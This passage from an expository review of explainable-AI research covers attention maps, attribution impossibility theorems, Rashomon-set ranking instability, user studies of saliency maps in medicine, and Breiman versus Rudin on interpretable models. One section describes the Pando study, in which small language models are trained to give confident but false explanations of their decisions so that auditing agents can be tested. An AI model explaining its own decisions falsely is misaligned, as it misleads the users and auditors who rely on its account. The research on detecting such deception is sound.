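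Zhu and colleagues tested this model on V* Bench, which asks about fine details and relative positions in images. It answered 83.8% of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 77.7% when they masked random regions, and to 36.5% when they masked the same number of regions where the grounder's attention was highest. General damage to the image explains only a small part of the larger drop, so the attended regions contained information that the model needed. Adding and training the grounder also raised accuracy from 79.6% to 83.8%, so the extra attention map didn't reduce it.

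The result is less informative about ordinary attention. During training, Zhu and colleagues rewarded the grounder when its attention resembled a map from a separate vision-language model and the answer was right. This encourages the grounder to attend to regions relevant to the question, and masking those regions would hurt almost any model. If the original Qwen3-VL lost just as much accuracy with the same regions masked, the grounder's map would be good at showing where the evidence is but would show little about the grounder in particular.

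### The right region and the wrong words

A model can also attend to the evidence without using it correctly. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave models 3,000 pairs of photos in which an object changes colour, moves or disappears from one photo to the other. Because the location of each difference is known, researchers can check whether the model attended to it.

Lv and colleagues show two kinds of failure. In one, the model puts hardly any attention on the region that changed and seems to guess. In the other, it attends to the right region but describes it wrongly. They interpret the second kind as the model inventing an explanation that overrides what it saw. A simpler explanation is that the model misread the region, and we can't tell from the attention map which is right. They illustrate both failures with individual cases, which don't establish how common either is.

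They also found that Qwen2.5-VL's attention to the image falls as it writes its reasoning, and they attribute some of the errors to this. But visual evidence can pass through the words of the reasoning, as it did with the officer's cap in VTRACE's example, so falling attention doesn't necessarily mean the evidence is lost.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports the second kind of failure in several families of vision-language models. Their deeper layers focused on the relevant part of the image even when the answer was wrong. Using this attention to highlight the relevant part for the model improved its answers without retraining. The improvement shows that the deeper layers had located useful evidence, but it doesn't show whether the original wrong answers depended on that evidence.

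### When attention is usable evidence

A 2026 paper by Song, Wang and colleagues, which Wahba and colleagues cite, calls the faithfulness of visual attention "heterogeneous" in its title. The older text experiments suggest one reason. When Jain and Wallace's network predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling its attention weights changed the prediction a lot, but when it predicted no diabetes, very different weights often gave the same result. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words are near-certain signs of diabetes, so attending to them matters, whereas the absence of diabetes isn't written in any particular place. Similarly, attention is more likely to be informative for a question about a small object than for one about the weather. The choice of heads used in a map also matters, since WISH found that heads whose attention matched an object's outline could have little effect on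 the answer.

Attention weights are most trustworthy when the model has only one attention layer, its inputs haven't been mixed before that layer, and its accuracy falls when all the weights are made equal. Few multimodal networks meet these conditions. In the others, attention is better used to choose which region to cover in a deletion test. With ten random regions as a control, the test takes 12 runs of the model, compared with 65 for a full occlusion map of 64 cells.

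This shortcut can confirm that the chosen region mattered, but it can't show that the other regions didn't. A region with little attention may still have affected the answer, because its information can pass through other patches or through words the model has already written. A doctor therefore can't conclude from a dark area on an attention map that the model didn't use that part of an X-ray.

Rajaram and Manchanda could have checked their brand names the same way, by deleting the name from each transcript and comparing the change in predicted sentiment with the change from deleting random words. This would have tested the name itself, not just the vector at its position.

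## What can no attribution method guarantee?

Unlike attention weights, integrated gradients and Shapley values are mathematically guaranteed to give attributions that add up to the change in output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that for integrated gradients this completeness is a theorem about the method, so it doesn't depend on the dataset. But someone looking at the map of the kettle review may want to know whether a slightly less weary voice would lower the complaint score, and a correct total doesn't show that. One impossibility theorem shows that complete attributions guarantee little about such questions. Another shows that when features carry the same information, no full ranking of them can be right for every equally accurate model.

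### One attribution, two opposite behaviours

Suppose a network has a single input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, and computes either x or 3x − 2x². Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the input an attribution of 1 in both cases. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises the first function, whose slope is 1, and lowers the second, whose slope is 3 − 4x, or −1 at x = 1. If x measures how weary a voice sounds, a little more weariness would raise the first network's complaint score for a review and lower the second's.

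Nobody can use the attribution to tell the two networks apart. Suppose someone who sees an attribution of 1 guesses "rising" with probability p. They are right about the first network with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1 for any p, as they would for someone who tossed a coin without looking at the attribution.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result for methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of single-input functions, each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. The theorem covers any two behaviours a user might want to tell apart within a chosen distance of the current input, such as rising and falling, or changing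 and staying flat. If the class of possible models is rich enough, no rule based on the attribution alone can guarantee that its success rates at identifying the two behaviours add up to more than 1.

For each behaviour, the proof constructs a model with a misleading attribution. It fixes the model's output near the input, then changes the function farther from the input until the output at the baseline gives the desired attribution. This requires at least part of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood of the input, as a black image or a second of silence usually does. The model class must also contain functions that continue as a few linear pieces outside the neighbourhood, which ReLU networks can represent. With several inputs, the proof uses a model that depends on only one of them, and linearity ensures that the others don't affect its attribution.

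The same construction shows that an attribution of zero doesn't mean an input is unimportant. The function |x − 0.5| + 0.5 equals 1 at both the baseline and the input, so the attribution is 0, yet the slope at the input is 1. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials where Shapley values near zero were taken to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival, but that conclusion doesn't follow from the Shapley values alone.

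### What a limit on the model adds

The theorem doesn't apply if the model class is simple enough. If both networks had to be straight lines, an attribution of 1 would fix the slope at 1, which would determine how the output changes with the input.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some model behavior on randomly drawn data that the prediction alone would allow. By this standard, SHAP values are informative for decision trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth.

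Plain gradients aren't complete, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't cover them. They prove that the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the changes are small enough. But the gradient alone doesn't show how small they must be, because a function can turn around at any distance from the input, however short. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative about other data points even if the slope has a maximum size, but become informative if there is also a limit on how quickly the slope can change. For 3x − 2x², the slope changes by 4 per unit of x. A reader who knows that limit and sees a slope of −1 at x = 1 can be sure that the function is falling everywhere within 0.25 of that point.

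The negative results hold for any finite number of explained inputs, so explaining more inputs doesn't solve the problem. But the standard is strict, because an explanation counts as informative only if it rules out some behaviour with certainty. Günther and colleagues deny that their results make explanations useless, and think uninformative ones can still help with exploring data or debugging code. Their proofs cover tabular data, and don't directly apply to networks for images or text.

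### Are the misleading models rare?

The theorem shows that misleading models exist, and it requires an attribution rule to work for all of them. A user could reasonably object that training doesn't select for misleading models. If training rarely produced networks like 3x − 2x², attributions could still be right most of the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues reply with a calculation and an experiment. The calculation uses simple curves, such as ax² − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the input is 1, and the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The slope at the input is 2a − 1. The output at the input is a − 1 and the average output at the baseline is 0.64a, so the attribution, which is the difference between them, is 0.36a − 1. The slope and the attribution have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and about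 2.8, which is true of 31% of the curves. For a range of similar cases, they put the share between 25% and 50%.

The experiment used ten neural networks for each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular data and three of small images. Changing one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range showed how each network actually behaved. The attributions were then used to infer whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler local methods, including plain gradients and LIME, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

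So the failures also occur outside contrived functions, but the image results are less damaging than they look because each feature was a single pixel. People who use a saliency map usually want to know whether a region mattered, and an attribution relative to a baseline is better suited to that question than to what happens if one pixel gets slightly brighter. A method can fail on one question and still do well on another, as integrated gradients did on Zhang and McMillan's deletion test.

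### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. One extra run is enough to check whether the kettle verdict would survive if silence replaced the sigh. Testing whether a slightly less weary voice would lower the score takes a few runs with edited recordings. No impossibility theorem rules this out, because the answer comes from the model's outputs and not from a summary of them.

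Questions about every possible change in a range are harder. If the output can't change faster than some known rate, a large effect has to extend over a minimum stretch of inputs, so enough random queries will find it. Bilodeau and colleagues consider whether changing the ten pixels of a watermark by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, for a model whose output can't change faster than its input. With about 20,000 runs of the model, random search detects such an effect more than 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the search is impractical for a whole image. It is practical for narrow questions, such as whether a network relies on one particular mark.

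### When equally accurate models disagree

Querying a network directly can establish what that network does. Researchers often want to make a broader claim, such as that the soundtrack matters more than the transcript for detecting complaints. To support that claim, they need the ranking to hold for other networks that do the task equally well.

The set of models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best one is called the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, write it as

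R = {f : L(f) ≤ L* + ε}

where L(f) is the error of model f on data that it wasn't trained on, L* is the lowest error of any model in the class, and ε is the tolerance. If the best network makes 10% errors and ε is 1 percentage point, every network with at most 11% errors belongs to the set. Nobody can list all of these networks, so researchers approximate the set by training many and keeping the good ones.

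Suppose that the transcript of every video contains exactly the words spoken on the soundtrack. Let t be 1 if the transcript contains a complaint and a be 1 if the speech does, so that t and a are always equal. Three networks could then make identical predictions for every video in the data:

| Network | Credit to transcript | Credit to soundtrack | Score for a complaint if the transcript is missing |
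| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| t | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5t + 0.5a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The credits are integrated gradients with a baseline of 0, and each row correctly describes its network. No accuracy test on the original videos can show which network is in use, because the three networks differ only on videos whose transcript and soundtrack don't match. Günther and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which two features are always equal, and prove that SHAP values are then uninformative about a simple class of functions. The values depend on the model's outputs for unequal features, which could be almost anything without changing a prediction on real data.

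Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn such disagreements into a theorem about rankings. They list three properties that people might want:

- A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it more credit.
- A stable ranking is the same for every model in the set.
- A complete ranking decides every pair, with no ties. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the output.

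No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if the set contains two models that order the same pair of features in opposite ways. A complete ranking must put either the transcript or the soundtrack first. If it puts the transcript first, then because it is stable, it must also do so for the network that computes a. But all the credit in that network belongs to the soundtrack, so a faithful ranking must put the soundtrack first, which is a contradiction. Putting the soundtrack first leads to the same contradiction with the network that computes t.

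Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. The core theorem assumes only that the two disagreeing models exist. While translating their wider theory into Lean, they found two inconsistencies that they had missed when checking by hand. They describe the earlier theorem less carefully, as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, although integrated gradients have both properties.

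Lean can't check whether a real training process produces disagreeing models. Caraker and colleagues argue that it will if features are correlated and are interchangeable in both the data and the training. A transcript and a soundtrack are not interchangeable in this sense, because they pass through different encoders and text may be much easier to learn from. Networks that rely on the soundtrack would still belong to the Rashomon set, but training might almost never produce them. A ranking could then be stable if it only has to cover the networks people actually train.

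Rankings need not be stable across networks, since faithful maps of two networks that rely on different evidence should differ. A hospital that checks its one X-ray classifier needs a faithful explanation of that classifier, which the theorem doesn't rule out. Stability matters when someone draws a conclusion about the task itself, as marketers do when they ask what makes viewers react to a video. It also matters when a company retrains its model and the stated reasons for its decisions change. In Caraker and colleagues' simulation of loan applications, 43% of rejected applicants would have received a different main reason depending on which of 25 models assessed them.

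### How often the order changes

In their best-known example, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 tree-based models on measurements of breast tumours. Two measures of size, the largest perimeter and the largest area, have a correlation of 0.98. SHAP ranked them in opposite orders in 48% of comparisons between models, close to the 50% expected by chance. Of all pairs of features, 37% changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons. Some of these reversals occurred because each model was tested on different patients, and the share fell to 23% when every model was tested on the same ones.

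Neural networks were less stable on the same data, with 87% of pairs changing order that often. To find out how much of this was noise in the explanations, Caraker and colleagues recomputed the approximate Shapley values for a single fixed network 20 times. Only 11% of pairs were unstable, so most of the disagreement came from differences between the networks.

They also surveyed 77 public datasets and found at least one unstable pair of correlated features in 68% of them. The problem is therefore common, but one unstable pair is enough for a dataset to be counted, so the figure doesn't show that most rankings are unreliable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more, probably in part because datasets with more features have more pairs that could flip.

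Correlation between two features isn't enough to make their ranking unstable. In data from Lending Club, a loan company, the applicant's age and the length of their credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age mattered about three times as much and the order didn't flip. It is less clear how much the features must differ to keep the order stable. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.9, a modest difference in the features' true effects left the flip rate at 48%, while in another simulation the same difference reduced it to zero.

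Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 image classifiers that differed only in random aspects of training, such as the initial weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, the networks' accuracy typically varied by less than half a percentage point around an average of about 86%. For up to half of the photos, at least two of the accepted networks predicted different classes. A photo counts toward that figure even if only one network differs from the rest, so any two networks disagree much less often.

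Apicella and colleagues compared saliency maps from pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same input, and found that the maps' highest-scoring features differed. Including only the most accurate networks hardly changed how much these features overlapped on images. The results were similar for plain gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation.

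### Averages over several models

Under the theorem, the only way to get a stable ranking is to allow ties. Caraker and colleagues recommend training several models, averaging their attributions, and reporting a tie when the average difference between two features' attributions is small compared with its statistical uncertainty.

The ties are essential because, when two features are interchangeable, averaging over more models shrinks the gap between them but leaves their order to chance. If one feature matters slightly more, averaging eventually reveals it, though this can take many models. For the two tumour measurements, the order differed in 45% of comparisons between single models and in 30% of comparisons between averages of 25 models. Caraker and colleagues report that it never changed with averages of 50, but they had only 50 models in total, so they probably had just one such average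 and nothing to compare it with. Their own formula gives an estimate of about 120 models to bring the rate down to 5%.

An average can also hide differences between individual networks. Suppose the transcript and the soundtrack each get an average credit of 0.5 across the networks. Every network may have used both equally, or half may have used only the transcript and the other half only the soundtrack. Apicella and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the spread along with the average. The standard deviation would be 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

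The difference matters to a company that has deployed one of these networks as soon as the captions fail. The company can find out which kind it has by running the network on a few videos without their transcripts, but not even the spread is enough to determine this.

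## Do saliency maps help people judge or correct a model?

A saliency map can be faithful and still not help the person reading it, so researchers also have to test maps on people, but many don't. Johnson and colleagues reviewed 29 papers on recognising emotions and related states from faces and voices, and in most of them, researchers judged their explanations by looking at a few examples. More informative studies give people a task and compare those who have maps with those who don't.

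### Predicting the model's answer

Studying a few good explanations of a model should make people better at predicting its answers. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 online participants. In each of three rounds, participants saw five practice images with a classifier's answers, then guessed its answers for seven new images. Most groups also saw saliency maps of the practice images. One control group saw no maps, and another saw maps from a program that marks conspicuous parts of an image without using the classifier.

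Participants saw no maps during the test. If they had, a map that revealed the classifier's answer would have let them guess perfectly without learning how the classifier works.

Each of the three tasks used a different classifier. One told huskies from wolves by the snow or grass in the background, and another sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't easily tell apart. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the huskies and the foxes, half of the classifier's answers shown were wrong, so participants couldn't succeed just by recognising the animal. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses in the last round, where chance is 50%. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image.

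| Maps during practice | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Maps that ignore the classifier | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Plain gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |

Over all three rounds, SmoothGrad was the only method that was significantly better than no map for both the huskies and the leaves. No method helped significantly with the foxes.

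Colin and colleagues suspect that this is because a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If a map highlights snow, people can infer a rule and apply it to the next photo, but if it highlights a fox's ear, they can't tell whether the classifier responded to the ear's length, colour or pointed tip. Consistent with this, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions looked alike in the two classes. That correlation comes from only three tasks, but the hypothesis would explain why better maps of the same kind might not help.

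They also compared each method's usefulness with its deletion score and found no positive relationship, so a good deletion score is a poor reason to expect a map to help users. This doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant to users, because deletion scores are a disputed measure of it.

Liang and colleagues ran a similar test with MultiViz, their software for explaining multimodal networks. People guessed how LXMERT would answer questions about photos. They were right 55.0% of the time when they saw only how important each part of the photo or question was, and 65.0% when they also saw cross-modal interactions. With the full software, which adds similar examples and shows how internal features contribute to the answer, they reached 81.7%. For a network that estimates sentiment from text, sound and video, the largest improvement came from adding similar examples, which raised people's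 accuracy from 78.3% to 100%.

These results are weak evidence for saliency maps. Each condition had only three people, and no group worked without explanations. The participants could also see the explanations while guessing, so some of the improvement may have come from explanations that revealed the answer.

### Noticing a wrong answer

Users of a deployed model more often need to know whether its answer is right. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) describes an experiment in which 320 laypeople accepted or rejected an image classifier's labels. Everyone saw the image, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images with the same label. One type of heatmap came from a program that finds the main object in a photo without using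 any information about the classifier's decision.

For ordinary photos of many kinds of objects, people who saw only the label and the confidence made the right choice an estimated 84.8% of the time. The best heatmap raised this to 88.8%. But the heatmap that didn't depend on the classifier did almost as well, within about two percentage points, so much of the benefit probably didn't come from learning what the classifier relied on. The heatmaps may have helped simply by drawing attention to the object.

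Even this benefit depended on the mix of images. In the actual test, two-thirds of the labels were wrong, and Grad-CAM users were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for people with no heatmap. People shown similar training images did better, at 76.1%. On dog breeds, which most laypeople don't know well, Grad-CAM users scored 60.6% and people without heatmaps scored 61.7%.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that people who saw explanations of the classifier accepted its labels more often. Grad-CAM tended to highlight the main object whether the label was right or wrong. If the classifier gets a dog's breed wrong, a map that highlights the dog still looks reasonable and gives the reader no reason to doubt the label.

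This extra trust can look like an improvement if a study reports only the overall accuracy of users' decisions. Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Without maps, a user accepts 72 of the right answers and rejects 10 of the wrong ones, which makes 82 correct decisions. With maps, the user accepts all 80 right answers but rejects only 4 wrong ones, which makes 84 correct decisions but leaves 16 errors undetected instead of 10.

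When photos of everyday objects had been slightly altered to fool the classifier, people with heatmaps did at least as well as people without them. But with dog photos altered in the same way, any kind of explanation tended to make people agree with the classifier's mistakes.

Experts also seem to do worse with Grad-CAM than with similar images. In a small follow-up with machine learning researchers, five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, and six who used similar images averaged 76.7%.

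A written explanation can supply some of what a saliency map leaves out. Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, trained a system to justify each answer with a sentence and an attention map showing the evidence. People then guessed whether the system had answered each question correctly, which it had in half the cases.

| Explanation | Questions about photos | Recognising activities |
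| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Sentence | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Sentence and attention map | 70.0% | 80.5% |

The result in the last row can't be credited to the map alone, because the version of the system with the attention map also wrote better sentences. The task was also easier than the one users normally face. Park and colleagues showed people the correct answer, which users rarely know when they ask a system, and hid the system's own answer. If the correct answer is "mowing the lawn" and the sentence describes a vacuum cleaner, it is obvious that the system was wrong.

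### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

Developers often use saliency maps to look for shortcuts, such as predicting a disease from a hospital's tag on the X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether this works when the developer doesn't know what to look for. They trained classifiers on X-rays and dog photos with a planted tag, striped pattern or blurred background. They called a model "spurious" if adding the planted cue to other images made it predict the associated class more than 85% of the time.

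Some of the failures clearly came from the maps themselves. None of the methods reliably revealed that a model relied on the blur. The tag was easier to see, but the maps also highlighted it for models that ignored it. For the dog photos, Adebayo and colleagues compared SmoothGrad's maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The similarity (1 means identical) was 0.76 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.73 for one that didn't. No method can highlight a tag that isn't in the image, so a developer who checks only clean images won't see it.

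They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). People who saw no explanations and didn't know about the cues gave normal and spurious models the same median rating of 4. With SmoothGrad maps, the median was 4 for normal models and 3 for spurious ones.

Adebayo and colleagues call the maps ineffective because people who saw them gave spurious models a rating of 3, which isn't a rejection. That standard is sensible for a safety check, though the maps did make people somewhat more cautious about the spurious models. Telling people about the possible cues didn't lower the rating any further. Their hesitation is understandable, because the maps could look similar for models that used the tag and models that didn't. The only group that rejected the spurious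 models, with a median rating of 2, knew about the cues and saw scores for named concepts instead of maps.

The husky experiment seems to contradict this, since Grad-CAM helped participants a great deal even though they had to discover the importance of the snow for themselves. But every photo had a background and half the answers shown were wrong, so participants had plenty of evidence that something other than the animal mattered. A developer who checks an accurate model on typical images gets far fewer hints. The husky participants also had to work out a rule, whereas those in the later study had to decide whether a model was fit for use.

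*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a way to measure whether they do, which works for all types of explanation. Such a measure can show that an explanation contains the information, but a user still has to notice it.

### Reading medical scans

The most useful clinical comparison is between doctors who see only a model's prediction and doctors who also see an explanation. *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation* (2024) made this comparison with 35 neurosurgeons, who each graded brain tumours in 25 MRI scans. Their average accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and explanation. The further improvement from the explanation was not significant.

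An earlier study of the same task, *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022), suggests why. It tested 16 saliency methods on networks that combine four types of MRI scan. Doctors use these scan types for different purposes, and one reported spending 90% of their time on a single type, T1C. A useful map should therefore show which scan mattered as well as which part of it.

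Jin and colleagues trained a network on artificial tumours to test the maps against a known answer. When the T1C scan and another scan type indicated different grades, the network followed T1C 99% of the time. On the T1C scan, an average of 49% of the best method's highlighting fell inside the tumour, compared with 2% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM also produced a single map for all four scans, so it couldn't show which one mattered. Most of the other methods identified the more important scan types in real patients, but the results varied widely between cases.

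Six neurosurgeons rated how well the maps matched their clinical judgement. They tended to assume that the maps showed exactly how the model had decided, and then accepted or rejected its prediction according to how sensible the map looked. But when Jin and colleagues scored the maps' plausibility automatically, the scores for right and wrong predictions overlapped heavily. The neurosurgeons also barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

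High ratings from clinicians are little evidence that heatmaps help people judge a model. Clinicians rated the heatmaps of *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility on average. But all 100 heatmaps came from correctly classified images, so the ratings can't show whether heatmaps for wrong predictions would have looked less plausible.

A saliency map may still help a doctor find a small nodule even if it explains the model poorly. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images with and without Grad-CAM maps. With the maps, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. However, they always read the images without the maps first, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the same images again. The maps also matched the radiologists' outlines of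 tumours well.

When a saliency map points to the wrong place, the cause is often unclear. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods with radiologists, using outlines by other radiologists as the reference. Grad-CAM did best overall, but its overlap with the reference was on average 26.6% worse than the radiologists'. Its brightest point fell inside the outline 29.4% less often than the point the radiologists chose. Results varied by condition. Grad-CAM was 76.2% worse than the radiologists at outlining lung lesions but 56.1% better at outlining consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

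The model was very good at detecting tubes and other medical devices, yet Grad-CAM's brightest point hit the device only 35.7% of the time. The map may have been wrong, or it may have correctly shown that the model relied on something beside the device. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish between these explanations. The test also didn't measure whether the maps changed anyone's diagnosis.

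### Keeping the reader the same

Giving the same reader different maps can separate the quality of a map from the skill of its reader. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pando*, with AI agents as the readers. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as approving a purchase if the price is below some limit. Each rule used one to four of the ten named fields in an input.

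Some copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a confident but false explanation, and some got no training in explanation. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with extra information, and had to predict the rest. The table shows the percentage it got right. Relevance patching, like gradients, scores how much each field mattered to the decision.

| Extra information | No training in explanation | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
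| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

Asking the model to explain its decisions worked best when it was truthful. When its explanation was false or it had not been trained to give one, attributions were more useful, improving accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 points. The advantage was larger when the agent had fewer decisions to learn from; with only three, relevance patching added about 10 points in both cases. Most other tools for inspecting the model's internals gave no reliable benefit.

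This is encouraging for attributions, because an auditor may well face a model whose own account is misleading. But the models were small and handled only text, with the relevant information already sorted into named fields. A heatmap of a photo doesn't sort information this way, and a person may not read it as systematically as the agents did.

Even in this favourable setting, Zhong and colleagues found the same limitation as in the fox experiment. For the most complicated rules, relevance patching made the agent much better at naming the fields that mattered, but only raised the share of decisions it predicted correctly from 57.2% to 60.8%. The attributions showed that the price mattered, for example, but the agent still had to work out the price limit.

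## Are models built to be interpretable less accurate?

In the *Pando* experiments, an interpretable-by-design model would have shown the agent the price limit directly. Researchers have argued for 25 years about how much accuracy such models lose. The loss depends heavily on the data. It is often small for tables of named features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and larger for photos.

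### Breiman's conflict

The statistician Leo Breiman took the pessimistic view in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), writing that "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict". His evidence came mostly from comparing single decision trees with random forests. A decision tree applies a series of questions to an input, such as whether a patient is over 40, and anyone can follow the path to its answer. A random forest takes a vote among perhaps 100 trees, each grown with some randomness. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, while he gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

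The forests made fewer errors than the trees on all ten of his datasets, but the difference varied a lot. On handwritten digits, the forest was wrong 6.2% of the time and the tree 17.1%. On a diabetes dataset, the error rates were 24.2% and 25.3%, so choosing the tree, which is easier to read, would have added only 1.1 percentage points of error.

Breiman advised researchers to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why", and Rajaram and Manchanda did this in their study of YouTube videos. But Breiman's comparison shows only that one kind of interpretable model is often less accurate than one kind of uninterpretable model. Another interpretable model might have come closer to the random forest's accuracy.

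### Rudin's reply

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that models don't have to be less accurate to be interpretable. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, where she writes that complex classifiers often predict no better than much simpler ones once the data is well prepared.

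One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a model made of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. The two had similar rates of true and false alarms on data from one Florida county. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it doesn't prove that three rules can match the best machine learning model. Rudin also cites studies in which standard and interpretable machine learning methods predicted re-arrest about equally well.

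She objects to comparing models on a fixed dataset. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on the same data. Understanding the results let the team correct errors in the data and build better features, which improved the predictions much more. If interpretability helps people find such errors, an interpretable model can end up more accurate than a black box that at first seemed better.

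Rudin's theoretical argument uses the Rashomon set, the models that are about equally accurate on a task. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that people can understand. The term goes back to Breiman, who saw the existence of many equally accurate models as a problem because they can imply that different variables matter. His example was a linear regression on five variables chosen from 30. There are about 140,000 ways to choose them, and many of the resulting equations may have errors within 1% of the lowest.

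The argument suggests that accurate, readable models probably exist, but Rudin presents it as a theory that is not yet established. It also gives no method for finding them. Finding the best short list of rules is computationally hard, whereas computing a gradient is easy. The argument helps only if the Rashomon set is large at the accuracy tolerance the application requires. For most purposes, a readable image classifier that makes 50% more errors than the best one falls outside that set.

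Her other main objection is to post-hoc explanations themselves. If an explanation matched everything the black box computes, it would be equal to the black box, and nobody would need the original. She concludes that explanations of black boxes must be wrong somewhere. This argument is convincing for explanations meant to stand in for the whole model, but too strong for narrower statements. For example, "Replacing the weary voice with a neutral one turns the verdict into praise" is exactly true of the kettle network for the sarcastic review, even though it describes only a small part of what the network computes.

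A heatmap can also be correct, but Rudin's more damaging point is that it may still explain very little. She shows a photo of a husky with two almost identical maps from the same classifier, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the first would probably think it explained why the classifier recognised a dog.

### Sixteen readable models on 216 datasets

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) used 216 tabular datasets to compare 16 methods that they class as interpretable. The task was to predict a number in 137 of the datasets and a yes-or-no outcome in the other 79.

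Explainable boosting machines ranked first at predicting numbers. These models learn one curve per feature and add up the curves' values, and they can also include effects of pairs of features. The formula for the kettle reviews, −2w + v + 4wv, has this form, with one term for the words, one for the voice and one for the pair. The next group included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Plain linear regression ranked near the bottom.

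For yes-or-no outcomes, explainable boosting machines performed slightly better than the other methods, and naive Bayes performed badly. The results of the rest overlapped so much that Billa and colleagues couldn't predict from a dataset's characteristics which would perform best.

The benchmark compares only interpretable models, so it doesn't measure how far they are behind black boxes. It does show that accuracy depends on which interpretable model is used. When a neural network outperforms linear regression in a study, the reason may be only that linear regression was a poor choice, since a model made of curves can be much more accurate and still be easy to plot.

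Polynomial regression, which adds squares and products of features to a linear model, was more accurate than plain linear regression but had far more terms to read. A method that searches for the smallest good decision tree produced more compact trees than the usual algorithm, but they were slightly less accurate and took about 100 times as long to train. Symbolic regression did worse relative to other methods on larger datasets, apparently because its selection rule strongly favored very short formulas even when there was enough data to support longer ones.

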